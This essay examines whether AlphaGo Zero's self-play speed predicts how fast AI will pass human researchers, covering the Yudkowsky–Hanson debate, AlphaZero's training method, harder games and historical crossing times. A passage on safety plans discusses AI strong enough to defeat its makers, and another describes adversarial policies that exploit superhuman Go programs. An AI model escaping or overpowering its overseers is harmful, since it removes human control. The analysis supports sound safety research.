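# Do Self-Play Games Predict How Fast AI Will Pass Human Researchers?

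## The argument from Go and the objection to it

In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It began with random moves and, after three days of practice against itself, played better than any human. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper that describes it, reports that the training used no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the basic rules. Some writers on the future of AI take this speed as a guide to scientific research, above all research on AI itself. They argue that because AI passed through the whole range of human ability at Go in days, it will not stay long at the level of human scientists either. Others reply that Go is a poor guide. A computer can simulate a game of Go exactly and at almost no cost, and the rules determine who won. A researcher with a new idea has to pay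 for an experiment, wait for it, and work out what the result means.

### Go, self-play and research

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A stone with enemy stones on all its neighbouring points is removed from the board. The rules take minutes to learn, but Eric Jang, interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), estimates that with about 361 choices for a move and games of up to 300 moves, there are more lines of play than atoms in the universe. Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo and found that the way people end a game doesn't suit a computer. Human players agree that the game is over and who holds which territory, and if they disagree they play on. A program needs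 a definite score to train on, so Go programs use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which settle every final position by counting.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Self-play is the special case in which the system improves by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent gets better as it does, and it can keep generating games for as long as the computers run. Self-play at Go uses a simulator, a program that computes what follows from an action, so the system can practise without touching the real world. It also needs a verifier, which is any process that determines whether an attempt is right or which of two attempts is better. The rules of Go serve as both simulator and verifier.

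The human range is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human, and a crossing is AI's progress from the bottom of that range to above its top. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) describes Go ranks running from 30 kyu for a beginner up to at least 9 dan for a top professional, so anyone discussing a crossing in Go can say exactly which humans they are counting. Researchers have no such ranking, and their range is much wider if it starts with a first-year doctoral student than if it starts with a scientist who has ten years of published work.

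AI research is a cycle of choosing a question, designing an experiment to help answer it, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the results. Research capability is the ability to carry out the whole cycle without a human doing any of the steps. AI is better at some of these steps than others. When Jang handed much of the Go project to Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, they were very good at tuning a program to raise a given score. They could also take a description of a graph, run all the experiments needed to produce it and write up the likely causes of the results. They were poor at picking the next experiment and at noticing when a whole line of work had stopped making sense. Jang often had to spot faults in the underlying software himself and ask the right question before the model could find the cause. This was in May 2026, and he thought the stronger models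 then arriving might remove these weaknesses altogether.

The dispute is mostly about reference classes. A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a young driver looks at other young drivers, and the price depends heavily on which drivers count as similar. Using how fast AI passed human Go players to predict how fast it will pass human researchers puts Go and research in the same reference class.

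### What Yudkowsky argued in 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), within days of DeepMind's announcement. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. The title refers to his earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a single AI system whose abilities grow so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind.

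As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson thought that an AI system's architecture, or basic design, matters less than the knowledge accumulated in each field and the specialised components that many companies build. On that view, AI should advance gradually, because each field needs its own knowledge and components, and no single laboratory can supply them all.

AlphaGo Zero looked like a counterexample to Hanson's view. Go players had developed tactics and standard opening sequences over centuries, and experts taught them to children from an early age. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, and the program got stronger. The design also became simpler. Earlier versions used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. It ran on four of Google's own chips and did not depend on a market of component suppliers. Yudkowsky allowed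 that other companies might be unable to copy it because they lacked the chips or the expertise. He did not think this helped Hanson, since either way one laboratory had pulled far ahead without the wider industry.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. Within two years, Go programs went from having no real chance against a professional to a level where, by his account, DeepMind was hardly bothering with the contest any more. His main reason for expecting a foom had always been self-improvement, meaning AI that works on making AI better. But in Go, people did the redesigning. He concluded that very rapid gains do not even require self-improvement, and that one should be more ready to expect them elsewhere.

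He granted that AlphaGo was not a general intelligence. But he argued that if Hanson were right that progress will be slow and piecemeal even for systems with humanlike generality, it should already be slow and piecemeal for systems without it. He called AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence", a weaker claim than people make when they cite Go as if it settled the matter. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

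Yudkowsky also anticipated the obvious objection that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He conceded the point, but replied that humans still took centuries to learn to play it, even though the rules and the board gave them all the information there was. He argued that anyone who still expects gradual progress must now believe three things together. The real world must contain facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. Humans must have gathered those facts slowly, through culture. And AI must be unable to absorb them quickly from humans, although humans absorb them from each other. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

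A comment under the post made a rough estimate of how slowly humans learned Go. Someone who plays two games a day for 60 years gets through about 44,000 games. With 120 million players over the whole of history, that makes some five trillion games, against about five million for AlphaGo Zero, so the program seems to have learned about a million times more efficiently per game than humanity did. But AlphaGo Zero needed over a hundred times as many games as one devoted player. Other readers objected that counting games misses how people learn Go, since strong players spend much of their time on set problems and on going over games together. The estimate supports Yudkowsky if the comparison is with all human players, most of whom played for fun and never wrote anything down, but much less if it is with a good student who has a good teacher.

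His answer shows that the time humans took to master a field is a bad measure of how long a machine will need, at least where the machine has all the relevant information from the start. Research may not be such a field. A new method for training language models may work or fail for reasons that nobody can work out by reasoning alone, and then the missing fact has to come from an experiment. The first assumption on Yudkowsky's list, that there are facts which fast thinking alone will not deliver, is close to an ordinary description of empirical science, although he meant the list to seem far-fetched. It remains unclear how many such facts research needs and how quickly AI can get them.

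### The objection, and Hanson's reply

The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) made the standard objection the same month. Go is a tightly constrained game in which both players see everything, and AlphaGo Zero's training depended on accurate simulation of millions of games. For many practical problems, such simulation would take too much computing, or nobody knows the rules well enough to write the simulator. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post, signed Zvi, gave a fuller list of the features that make Go easier for AI: the number of possible moves is large but finite and known, chance plays no part, it is always clear who won, and a player who can see the board doesn't need to know the earlier moves. Another reader pointed out that people learn most of what they know from other people, whereas in Go everything is in the board and the moves.

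In AI research the verifier is the hardest of these to replace. Patel's example, in his conversation with Jang, was scaling laws, the regular way in which language models improve with more computing power and data. They turned out to be among the most useful findings in the field, yet it is hard to imagine an automatic test written in 2015 that could distinguish the paper that reported them from any other paper containing a graph. Jang agreed that this is difficult but was hopeful that there was a way around it. DeepMind's researchers developed their skills on games and went on to build good language models, so perhaps an automated researcher could also practise on problems with quick, certain answers and apply what it learned to other problems. Patel was unconvinced, because for years people had blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to the older approach.

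In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson agreed that an economy run on AI could well grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else put together over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that AI had often progressed quickly in single fields but slowly when averaged over all fields, and he estimated that reaching human-level breadth might take centuries at past rates. He hardly mentioned simulators or scores.

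Hanson then chose simple, general tools as the reference class for AlphaGo Zero. Computer science has produced many such tools. Sorting procedures order lists better than any human, and linear regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. None of them brought general intelligence close. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more to follow, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to the last. He accepted that architecture matters a great deal within a single simple tool. But he argued that most real problems require combinations of tools so complicated that managing them becomes the main difficulty, and that the many details then matter more than any one clever design.

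Hanson described an opposing view, that once enough good tools exist, a few obvious combinations of them might do nearly every job, so whoever found the last tool would gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. He disagreed, but thought neither side could easily prove the other wrong. The best evidence would come from examining how complex strong, broad systems are. The human brain is arguably one such system, and artificial ones would in time be others. A single capable program that happens to rely on one simple tool is only weak evidence.

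Hanson's objection overlooks that AlphaGo Zero replaced a more complicated system and outplayed it, rather than just adding one more tool. If each generation of AI keeps absorbing the specialised parts of the one before, Hanson's mass of detail will shrink over time. Some later evidence points that way. Daniel Kokotajlo, returning to Yudkowsky's post after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, remarked that much of it applied there too, because a simple, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs. Hanson's timescale of centuries also looks much less plausible now, since by 2026 Jang could leave a language model to run his experiments. But GPT-3 fits the argument from Go poorly, because it learned from a huge body of human writing, and AlphaGo Zero did without that kind of human knowledge.

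In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said his view would shift in response to big, lumpy innovations that make a large difference to a system's performance, and to evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. He also wanted people who expect powerful AI soon to offer models built on the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases have gone and setting aside the inner details of this one. His own similar cases were the whole economy and the whole history of software. AI research is far narrower than the economy and far broader than Go, so neither man's favourite comparison fits it well.

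### The claim of thirty minutes

Yudkowsky returned to Go in February 2023 on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, when one of the hosts asked why humanity would not see a disaster coming. He answered that Go programs could first compete with professionals, that they beat the world champion a year later, and that after another year a program taught itself from nothing in three days. He said the program was equivalent to a human player for something like 30 minutes, on a particular floor of a DeepMind building.

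The figure is second-hand. Yudkowsky credited it to the writer Gwern, said that he had forgotten the exact words, and was unsure whether they referred to AlphaGo Zero or its successor AlphaZero. He also did not say which humans the program was equivalent to, and the answer could change the number a great deal. Thirty minutes would be less than one per cent of a three-day training run. That is believable for the narrow range between a weak professional and a champion, but much less so for the range from beginner to champion. The figure also covers only one program's training and leaves out the time people spent learning to build such a program. AI Impacts, which includes development time from the first programs at a human beginner's level, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go.

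Yudkowsky said on Bankless that if the first powerful system does not improve that quickly, its makers will build another that does, much as DeepMind went from programs that trained slowly on human games to one that trained quickly without them. This argument is separate from the one based on the 30-minute figure, and arguably better, because it relies on a trend across several systems and does not depend on that figure being right.

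MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's general statement of its case, makes the same argument without mentioning the half hour. It says AI spent "little or no time" at the level of top human professionals in board games and in predicting the shapes of proteins. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI also points to hardware, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting more processors is easier than evolving a larger skull. MIRI thinks all this makes it much less likely that AI will get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists and engineers.

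### Three questions in one

That passage moves between two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether AI can exceed humans at research at all. Transistor speeds and the fields in which machines have overtaken people bear on this question, because they count against the idea that the best humans are near the limit of what is possible. The second is how long AI will stay near the human level before moving well past it, which faster hardware does not settle. Someone can be certain that AI will surpass every living scientist and still expect it to take ten years to go from competent assistant to unrivalled researcher.

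Go is evidence about how long AI will take to cross the human range in research only if whatever made the crossing quick in Go is also present in research, or has a substitute there. People on both sides tend to infer too much from this. If Go turns out to be a bad comparison, the crossing in research could still be quick for other reasons, such as AI speeding up the work of building its own successors. Nor would a quick crossing in research show that Go had been a good guide, since it might happen for reasons that were absent in Go.

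The length of the passage through human-level ability matters because some plans for making AI safe depend on it. Under these plans, AI of roughly human ability would do much of the research on controlling stronger AI, and researchers would study how these systems fail while people can still contain them. MIRI does not expect this to help. It argues that many of the dangers will not appear in weaker systems, so people will have to solve them at the first attempt, "with little time to iterate". Its critics object that this assumes a short passage. With two or three years of AI at about the human level, researchers could test a method, watch it fail and try another, and governments would have seen for themselves what was coming. A passage of three days would leave no time for such practice. Some who side with MIRI answer that even years of practice on weaker systems may not prepare anyone for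 the first one strong enough to defeat its makers.

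## How AlphaGo Zero learned so fast, and what changed in harder games

For three days, AlphaGo Zero repeatedly played a batch of games against itself, trained a neural network on them, and used the improved network to play the next batch. A neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to bring the function's output closer to a target. Usually people supply the targets, for instance by labelling photographs or recording what champions played. AlphaGo Zero produced its own targets, which improved as it got better at Go.

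### What happens in one game

The network takes in the current board position, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. It returns p, a list with a probability for each possible move (the 361 points and passing), and v, a forecast of the result for the player about to move. A v of +1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Before training, the network's adjustable numbers are random, so its output is useless.

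The program doesn't simply play the likeliest move in p. It first runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies from the current position. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these trials, called simulations, before every move. At each step of a simulation, the search takes the move that scores highest on this formula:

Q + k · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, and Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move. The constant k sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the new forecast to the averages of all the moves that led there.

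Suppose the search has run 1,600 simulations, so that √N is 40. A favourite with a probability of 0.5 that the search has already tried 1,000 times gets a bonus of about 0.02k. An untried move with a probability of only 0.01 gets 0.4k, twenty times as much. So the search eventually examines moves that the network underrates, and if the forecasts are good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to them. The program also mixes random noise into p at the current position, so that it occasionally tries even the least promising moves.

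The search ends with a new list of probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move. The program draws its move from π, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

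(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast with the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 for a position and that player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. With a forecast of −0.8, it would have been 0.04. The middle term compares the network's probabilities with the search's. It is the sum, over all moves, of the probability in π times the logarithm of the probability in p, with the sign reversed. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gave them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the term is about 1.19. It falls to its minimum, 0.64, if the network learns to match the search exactly. The last term is a small constant c times ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the adjustable numbers in the network (θ). It penalises large numbers, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

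The middle term uses each network's searches to train the next network. Even a weak network plays better with search, because the search looks ahead at some of the consequences of a move. Training then teaches the next network to propose immediately what the last one needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from those better proposals and looks further. *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), describes the gain in each round as small, but the gains add up. The results z tie the process to the rules of Go. If the forecasts v are badly wrong, the program loses games it was forecast to win, and the first term grows.

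Search also matters after training. On the Elo scale used to rate Go programs, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), the fully trained AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which makes the network alone weaker than the program that beat the European champion in 2015. More than 2,000 points of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore depend on trying moves out before choosing one, which requires something that computes what each move leads to. The same paper describes QZero, a newer program trained purely by self-play, whose network reached a rating of roughly 2,000 to 2,100 without search, the level of a strong amateur.

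### Nineteen games a second

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its 72 hours of training, or about 19 a second. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a game of 200 moves took 80 seconds, and around 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment. Across all the games, the search ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. AlphaGo Zero played its matches on four chips, but these only had to run one game at a time, so that number understates the computing power used for training.

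Two months later DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same procedure to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after eight hours it played Go better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero had needed 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. AlphaZero was faster because it played about nine times as many games per second, not because it learned more from each game. It ran half as many simulations per move, and 5,000 of Google's chips did nothing but generate games. Eight hours on 5,000 chips is 40,000 chip-hours, or about four and a half years on one chip.

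| Training run at Go | Length | Games | Games per second | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 3 days | 4.9 million | 19 | 1,600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 40 days | 29 million | 8 | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero | 34 hours | 21 million | 172 | 800 |
| KataGo | 19 days | 4.2 million | 2.6 | 600–1,000 on a quarter of moves, 100–200 on the rest |

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, showed that DeepMind's method used far more computation than necessary. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, trained on fewer than 30 graphics processors, overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 processors of the same type for about two weeks. KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the computation, partly because of general improvements to the training and partly because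 Wu built in knowledge of Go that AlphaZero had to learn through play.

So the three days depended partly on DeepMind's budget. Self-play games within a round don't depend on each other, so anyone with ten times the chips can play ten times as many at once. The number of games and simulations, which was enormous, is a better measure of how much the program had to learn. The procedure is also hard to get running. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) notes that many settings have to be right, that DeepMind published their values but not always the reasons for them, and that people who tried to reproduce AlphaGo Zero spent much of their time on tuning.

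### How long AlphaGo Zero played like a professional

AlphaGo Zero went from beginner to beyond the best human in about 33 hours. After three hours of training, it grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it had learned fundamentals such as which groups of stones can survive and how to weigh territory against influence over the rest of the board. At 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee. These figures can be used to check Bankless's claim that the program was level with humans for about 30 minutes.

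For the professional range alone, AlphaGo Fan can serve as the lower end and AlphaGo Lee as the upper end. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in 2015. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* gives their ratings as 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, a gap of 595 points. AlphaGo Zero would have had to gain about 1,200 points an hour to cover that gap in half an hour.

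Nothing in the published results suggests such a leap. Even if the program had ended its three days with the rating that the 40-day version reached, it would have gained only 40 points an hour after passing AlphaGo Lee. A leap would therefore have required its learning to slow thirtyfold at just that moment, but Plaat describes the learning as smooth throughout. The program learned faster in the early hours, but even if it had climbed 7,500 points in the first 36 hours, starting far below any beginner, it would have averaged only about 210 points an hour. It would take nearly three hours to cross the professional range at that rate, and fifteen hours at 40 points an hour.

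The structure of the training supports the same conclusion. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round, so its 4.9 million games took 196 rounds, or one every 22 minutes. Half an hour covers one or two rounds. A new network took over generating games only if it won at least 55% of its test games against the old one, a standard that makes sense when one expects small improvements.

AlphaGo Zero thus probably spent between three and fifteen hours at the professional level, or longer if one counts professionals weaker than AlphaGo Fan. Yudkowsky's figure of thirty minutes is too low by a factor of six or more. It would fit a range of only about 100 Elo points, a gap at which the better player wins 64% of games. That might separate two closely ranked champions, but not the weakest professional from the strongest. Even so, several hours would also have been too short for anyone to do much.

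Progress above the human range was slower. In the 40-day run, with a network twice as deep, the program took 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, a version about 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. By the end it beat Master in 89 of 100 games. Extending the steep early part of the curve past the best humans will overestimate how fast self-play improved, even in Go.

### What made Go easy to practise

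Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, a blog post on where AI can find material to learn from, lists the features that make Go and chess well suited to self-play. These features help in different ways, and some matter much more than others.

AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator that took little compute to run. It used the rules of Go both to carry out moves in its games and to work out the position after each move it considered in its search. Practice games had the same rules as matches, so what the program learned in practice also held in matches. Because each simulation took so little compute, the program could run 1.6 trillion of them. An error in the simulator would have done more damage than one might expect, because the search favors whichever moves score best, and a move that won only because of the error would score very well.

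The result was certain, but it contained little information. Wu points out that the forecast v has to learn from a single win or loss for a whole game of about 200 moves. If a player misjudged one corner and lost by half a point, the result doesn't show which corner it was. Wu therefore trained KataGo to also predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board, and it learned faster, even once it was about as good as a professional. A certain result is much more useful if it can be broken into parts, which is easy in Go because the score is a sum over the points of the board.

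AlphaGo Zero played against copies of itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. The result of a game between equal players carries one bit of information, the maximum for a win or a loss. If one player wins 99% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, and most games teach the program little. A fixed opponent, such as a champion or an older program, would be far too strong at first and too weak later.

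Plaat thinks AlphaGo Zero learned in days, when AlphaGo Lee had needed months, because self-play produces a curriculum. The learner gets easy problems first and harder ones as it improves, whereas a database of master games presents everything at once. This explanation is plausible, and other research on curricula supports it. But DeepMind also merged the networks, simplified the search, and removed engineer-designed features from the input, leaving only the stones. Comparing the two programs therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the curriculum.

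Quanta Magazine (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who gave another explanation: if you learn by imitating humans, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans". This limit applies only to systems that learn by imitation alone. AlphaGo Lee began with human games, but it beat Lee Sedol because it then improved through self-play.

Games were short and had few legal moves, about 250 in a typical Go position. Having few moves lets the network give each one a probability and the search compare the most promising ones. Short games produce a result quickly and leave fewer moves that could have caused a loss. AlphaZero showed that the list of moves can be much longer. Its chess network had to spread its probabilities over 4,672 possible moves and its shogi network over 11,259, yet it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the leading shogi program,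 Elmo, in under two. Frequent draws did not hurt its learning either. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

Finally, both players had full information, so the search always started from the true state of the game, and the program never had to guess what its opponent was holding or doing. That state includes more than the stones on the board because the rules forbid some repetitions, which is one reason the network also received the previous positions.

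DeepMind used the same procedure to train AlphaZero on all three games, but it trained a separate network for each, and a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't show that one system mastered all three, though it is sometimes taken as proof of that. The games also share nearly everything on the list, so we can learn little from them about what happens when something important is missing.

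### Games with something missing

#### MuZero and the missing rules

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched without using the game's rules. Instead, it learned a model of the game. Given an internal description of the current position and an imagined move, the model predicts the next internal description, the reward, the sensible next moves and the likely result. The description only has to contain what these predictions need, so it doesn't have to look like a board. MuZero searched inside this model much as AlphaZero had searched with the real rules, and it played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it also set records on Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to search with.

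MuZero is the best evidence that a learner can do without a hand-written simulator. It planned its moves with a learned model instead of the game's rules, but it still practised on the real game, which carried out every move exactly and gave the true result. It could play as often as its computers allowed, so it could correct the errors in its model. A robot or a chemist with a learned model would need real time and materials to make those corrections.

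#### AlphaStar and the missing start

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight over a map they can only partly see. They act continuously, choosing from an immense number of possible actions at every moment, and a decision in the first minute may determine who wins much later. DeepMind's AlphaStar used self-play, but Educating Silicon notes that it first had to learn from human games.

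Self-play is harder to start in StarCraft than in Go. Two Go players who place stones at random will still finish a game, and one of them will control more of the board, so the result is a noisy but useful signal for learning. In StarCraft, random clicking hardly ever produces an army or a sensible plan, so wins and losses provide very little information about how to play. Human games got AlphaStar past this stage and continued to give it strategies that it would have been unlikely to find by itself.

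DeepMind also found that playing against the latest copy wasn't enough. Some StarCraft strategies beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a learner that always adapts to its current opponent can cycle through them without improving. DeepMind therefore kept a league of past and present players, including some that it trained only to find the others' weaknesses. The final AlphaStar reached grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it wasn't clearly better than the best of them. Getting that far took years of research, human data and a much more elaborate training scheme.

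#### OpenAI Five and the missing cheapness

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Dota 2 also hides information from players, and each game involves about 20,000 decisions. Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five started from random play. In 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, though with a restricted choice of characters.

OpenAI Five needed a vast amount of practice. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) gives more than 10,000 years of play for Dota 2, 200 years for StarCraft II, and 4.9 million games for AlphaGo Zero. These figures are hard to compare because some are in years and one is in games. If a human game of Go lasts an hour, AlphaGo Zero's games come to about 560 years, which is more than the StarCraft figure. If a game of Dota lasts 45 minutes, 10,000 years is about 117 million games, or 24 times as many as AlphaGo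 Zero played. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar didn't start from nothing, which is partly why it needed less practice.

OpenAI's engineers also gave points during the game for things like collecting gold or killing opponents, because learning only from the result of a 45-minute game would have been very slow. To choose what to reward, someone had to know what leads to winning. Ten thousand years of play were possible only because computers can run thousands of copies of Dota at once, faster than people play it. OpenAI Five is therefore strong evidence that scale can make up for long games, hidden information and a huge choice of actions, as long as practice can be simulated quickly and in bulk, and someone can mark progress along the way.

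#### Cicero and the missing humans

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. In such a game, a perfect strategy guarantees at least an even result on average against any opponent, so a system can look for it by playing itself, without knowing anything about people. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. No one can win alone for long, so they negotiate in private, form alliances and sometimes betray them. Because the players can cooperate, no strategy offers the same guarantee, and which strategies work depends on how the other players are used to playing.

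Meta built a Diplomacy program called Cicero in 2022. According to the Cicero paper, quoted in Educating Silicon, an earlier self-play method was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly against several humans, even without conversation, because its play didn't fit the norms of its potential allies. In other experiments, programs that learned to talk through self-play invented language that nobody else could interpret. Self-play had tested their messages only between copies, where they worked well.

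Meta limited self-play by penalising Cicero during training for moving too far from the way humans play, and Cicero learned its language from human messages. In 40 online games of Diplomacy, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. AlphaStar needed human data to get started in StarCraft and could in principle have outgrown it, but Cicero needed human data throughout because it had to play with people, and no one had an exact simulator of people. Without one, more computing power would only have made Cicero better at playing with copies of itself.

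### Strategies that superhuman Go programs never met

Self-play programs have not found the perfect strategy for Go, even though one exists and the game is well suited to self-play. Plaat mentions early evidence from simulated robots that trained players can have weaknesses. Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents purely to exploit a fixed player in two-player contests, and found that these opponents could win by behaving in ways the player had never learned to handle.

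Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues then tried this on Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker used KataGo's own network to predict its replies and searched for positions where KataGo would make mistakes. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs easily beat the attacker.

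The attacker's main trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses enough stones to lose the game. More search made these defeats rarer but did not end them. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs the attacker had never faced in training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

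KataGo's millions of practice games did not expose this, most likely because both sides had the same blind spot. A copy that misjudges a ring as safe won't attack one, so the mistake rarely loses a game, and the network gets no signal to correct it. The verifier gave the right result for every game KataGo played, but it could only score the games that self-play produced.

The fault has proved harder to repair than to find. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds in which a new attacker finds a weakness and the program trains against it, and a different type of network trained from scratch. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but all of them failed when the researchers trained a new attacker against the defended program. Most of the new attacks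 were again variations on the ring.

This qualifies the claim that AI has crossed the human range in Go. AI has completely crossed that range in ordinary games against the strongest humans, and nobody expects this to reverse. But seven years after AlphaGo Zero, it had still not fully done so against determined humans trying to exploit a program's weaknesses, even though the rules of Go fit on a page.

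## How long the crossing took in training hours and in calendar years

AlphaGo Zero went from beginner to better than the best human at Go in about 33 hours of training. Go programmers took more than 30 years to cover the same range, about 8,000 times as long. The 33 hours are the training time of one system, and the 30 years are the calendar time the field needed to build a system that could learn so much. Most people who ask how fast AI will pass human researchers want an answer in calendar time. A government that hopes for several years in which AI is about as good as an ordinary scientist needs to know when laboratories will have such systems and when they will have much better ones, and it makes little difference whether each system trains for three days or three months.

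In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Katja Grace (2015) asked how long AI would need to get from the level of a normal human to Einstein's. She thought the common argument from brain size, which leads to the answer "not long at all", did not work in any straightforward way, and turned to more direct evidence. Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, and later wrote most of its histories of how long AI took to cross the human range at particular tasks.

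### Five crossings

| Task | AI reaches the bottom of the range | AI reaches the top | Years | Which humans count as bottom and top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38, at least 33 | a beginner; the world champion |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | a beginner; the highest-rated player |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | a beginner; the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | someone who has just learned the game; a strong professional |
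| Image classification (ImageNet) | not given | not given | 3 | a person without training at the task; a person with it |

Both dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. Using 1997 as the end would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40. The starting date is even less certain, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a program at 800 points in 1957 and seems to have given no source.

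Chess programs seem to have improved about as fast after leaving the human range as they did while moving through it. The best rating rose from 800 points in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average of about 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 in 2020, about 47 points a year. The comparison is rough, because averages over such long periods can hide changes in pace. If professional chess begins at 2,200 points, the level AI Impacts cites, programs improving at the average pace would have taken about 15 years to get from the level of the weakest professionals to that of the champion.

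For draughts, the crossing starts with a program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, which appeared on television in 1956 and could beat novices. It ends with Chinook, which took the world title from Marion Tinsley in 1994 without ever beating him in a match. Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six games, all of them drawn. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) warns that its sources contradict each other in places. In 2007 a Canadian team worked out how either player can always force a draw, so in one sense AI can no longer improve at draughts, as it still can at chess and Go.

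The StarCraft figure is probably too short for a full crossing. Korzekwa (2020), also for AI Impacts, ends the crossing with AlphaStar's win over MaNa, a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. Even the later AlphaStar was not clearly better than the best players, so the version that beat MaNa was still some way below the top of the human range. The starting date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original 1998 game, whereas AlphaStar played the sequel.

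Image classification is the exception. AI Impacts (2020) gives a crossing time of only three years on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a program has to sort into categories. An untrained person is already very good at seeing and mainly needs to learn the categories. The three years therefore cover a much narrower range of skill than the range from beginner to champion at Go, which takes a gifted child many years of full-time study.

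### From strong amateur to champion

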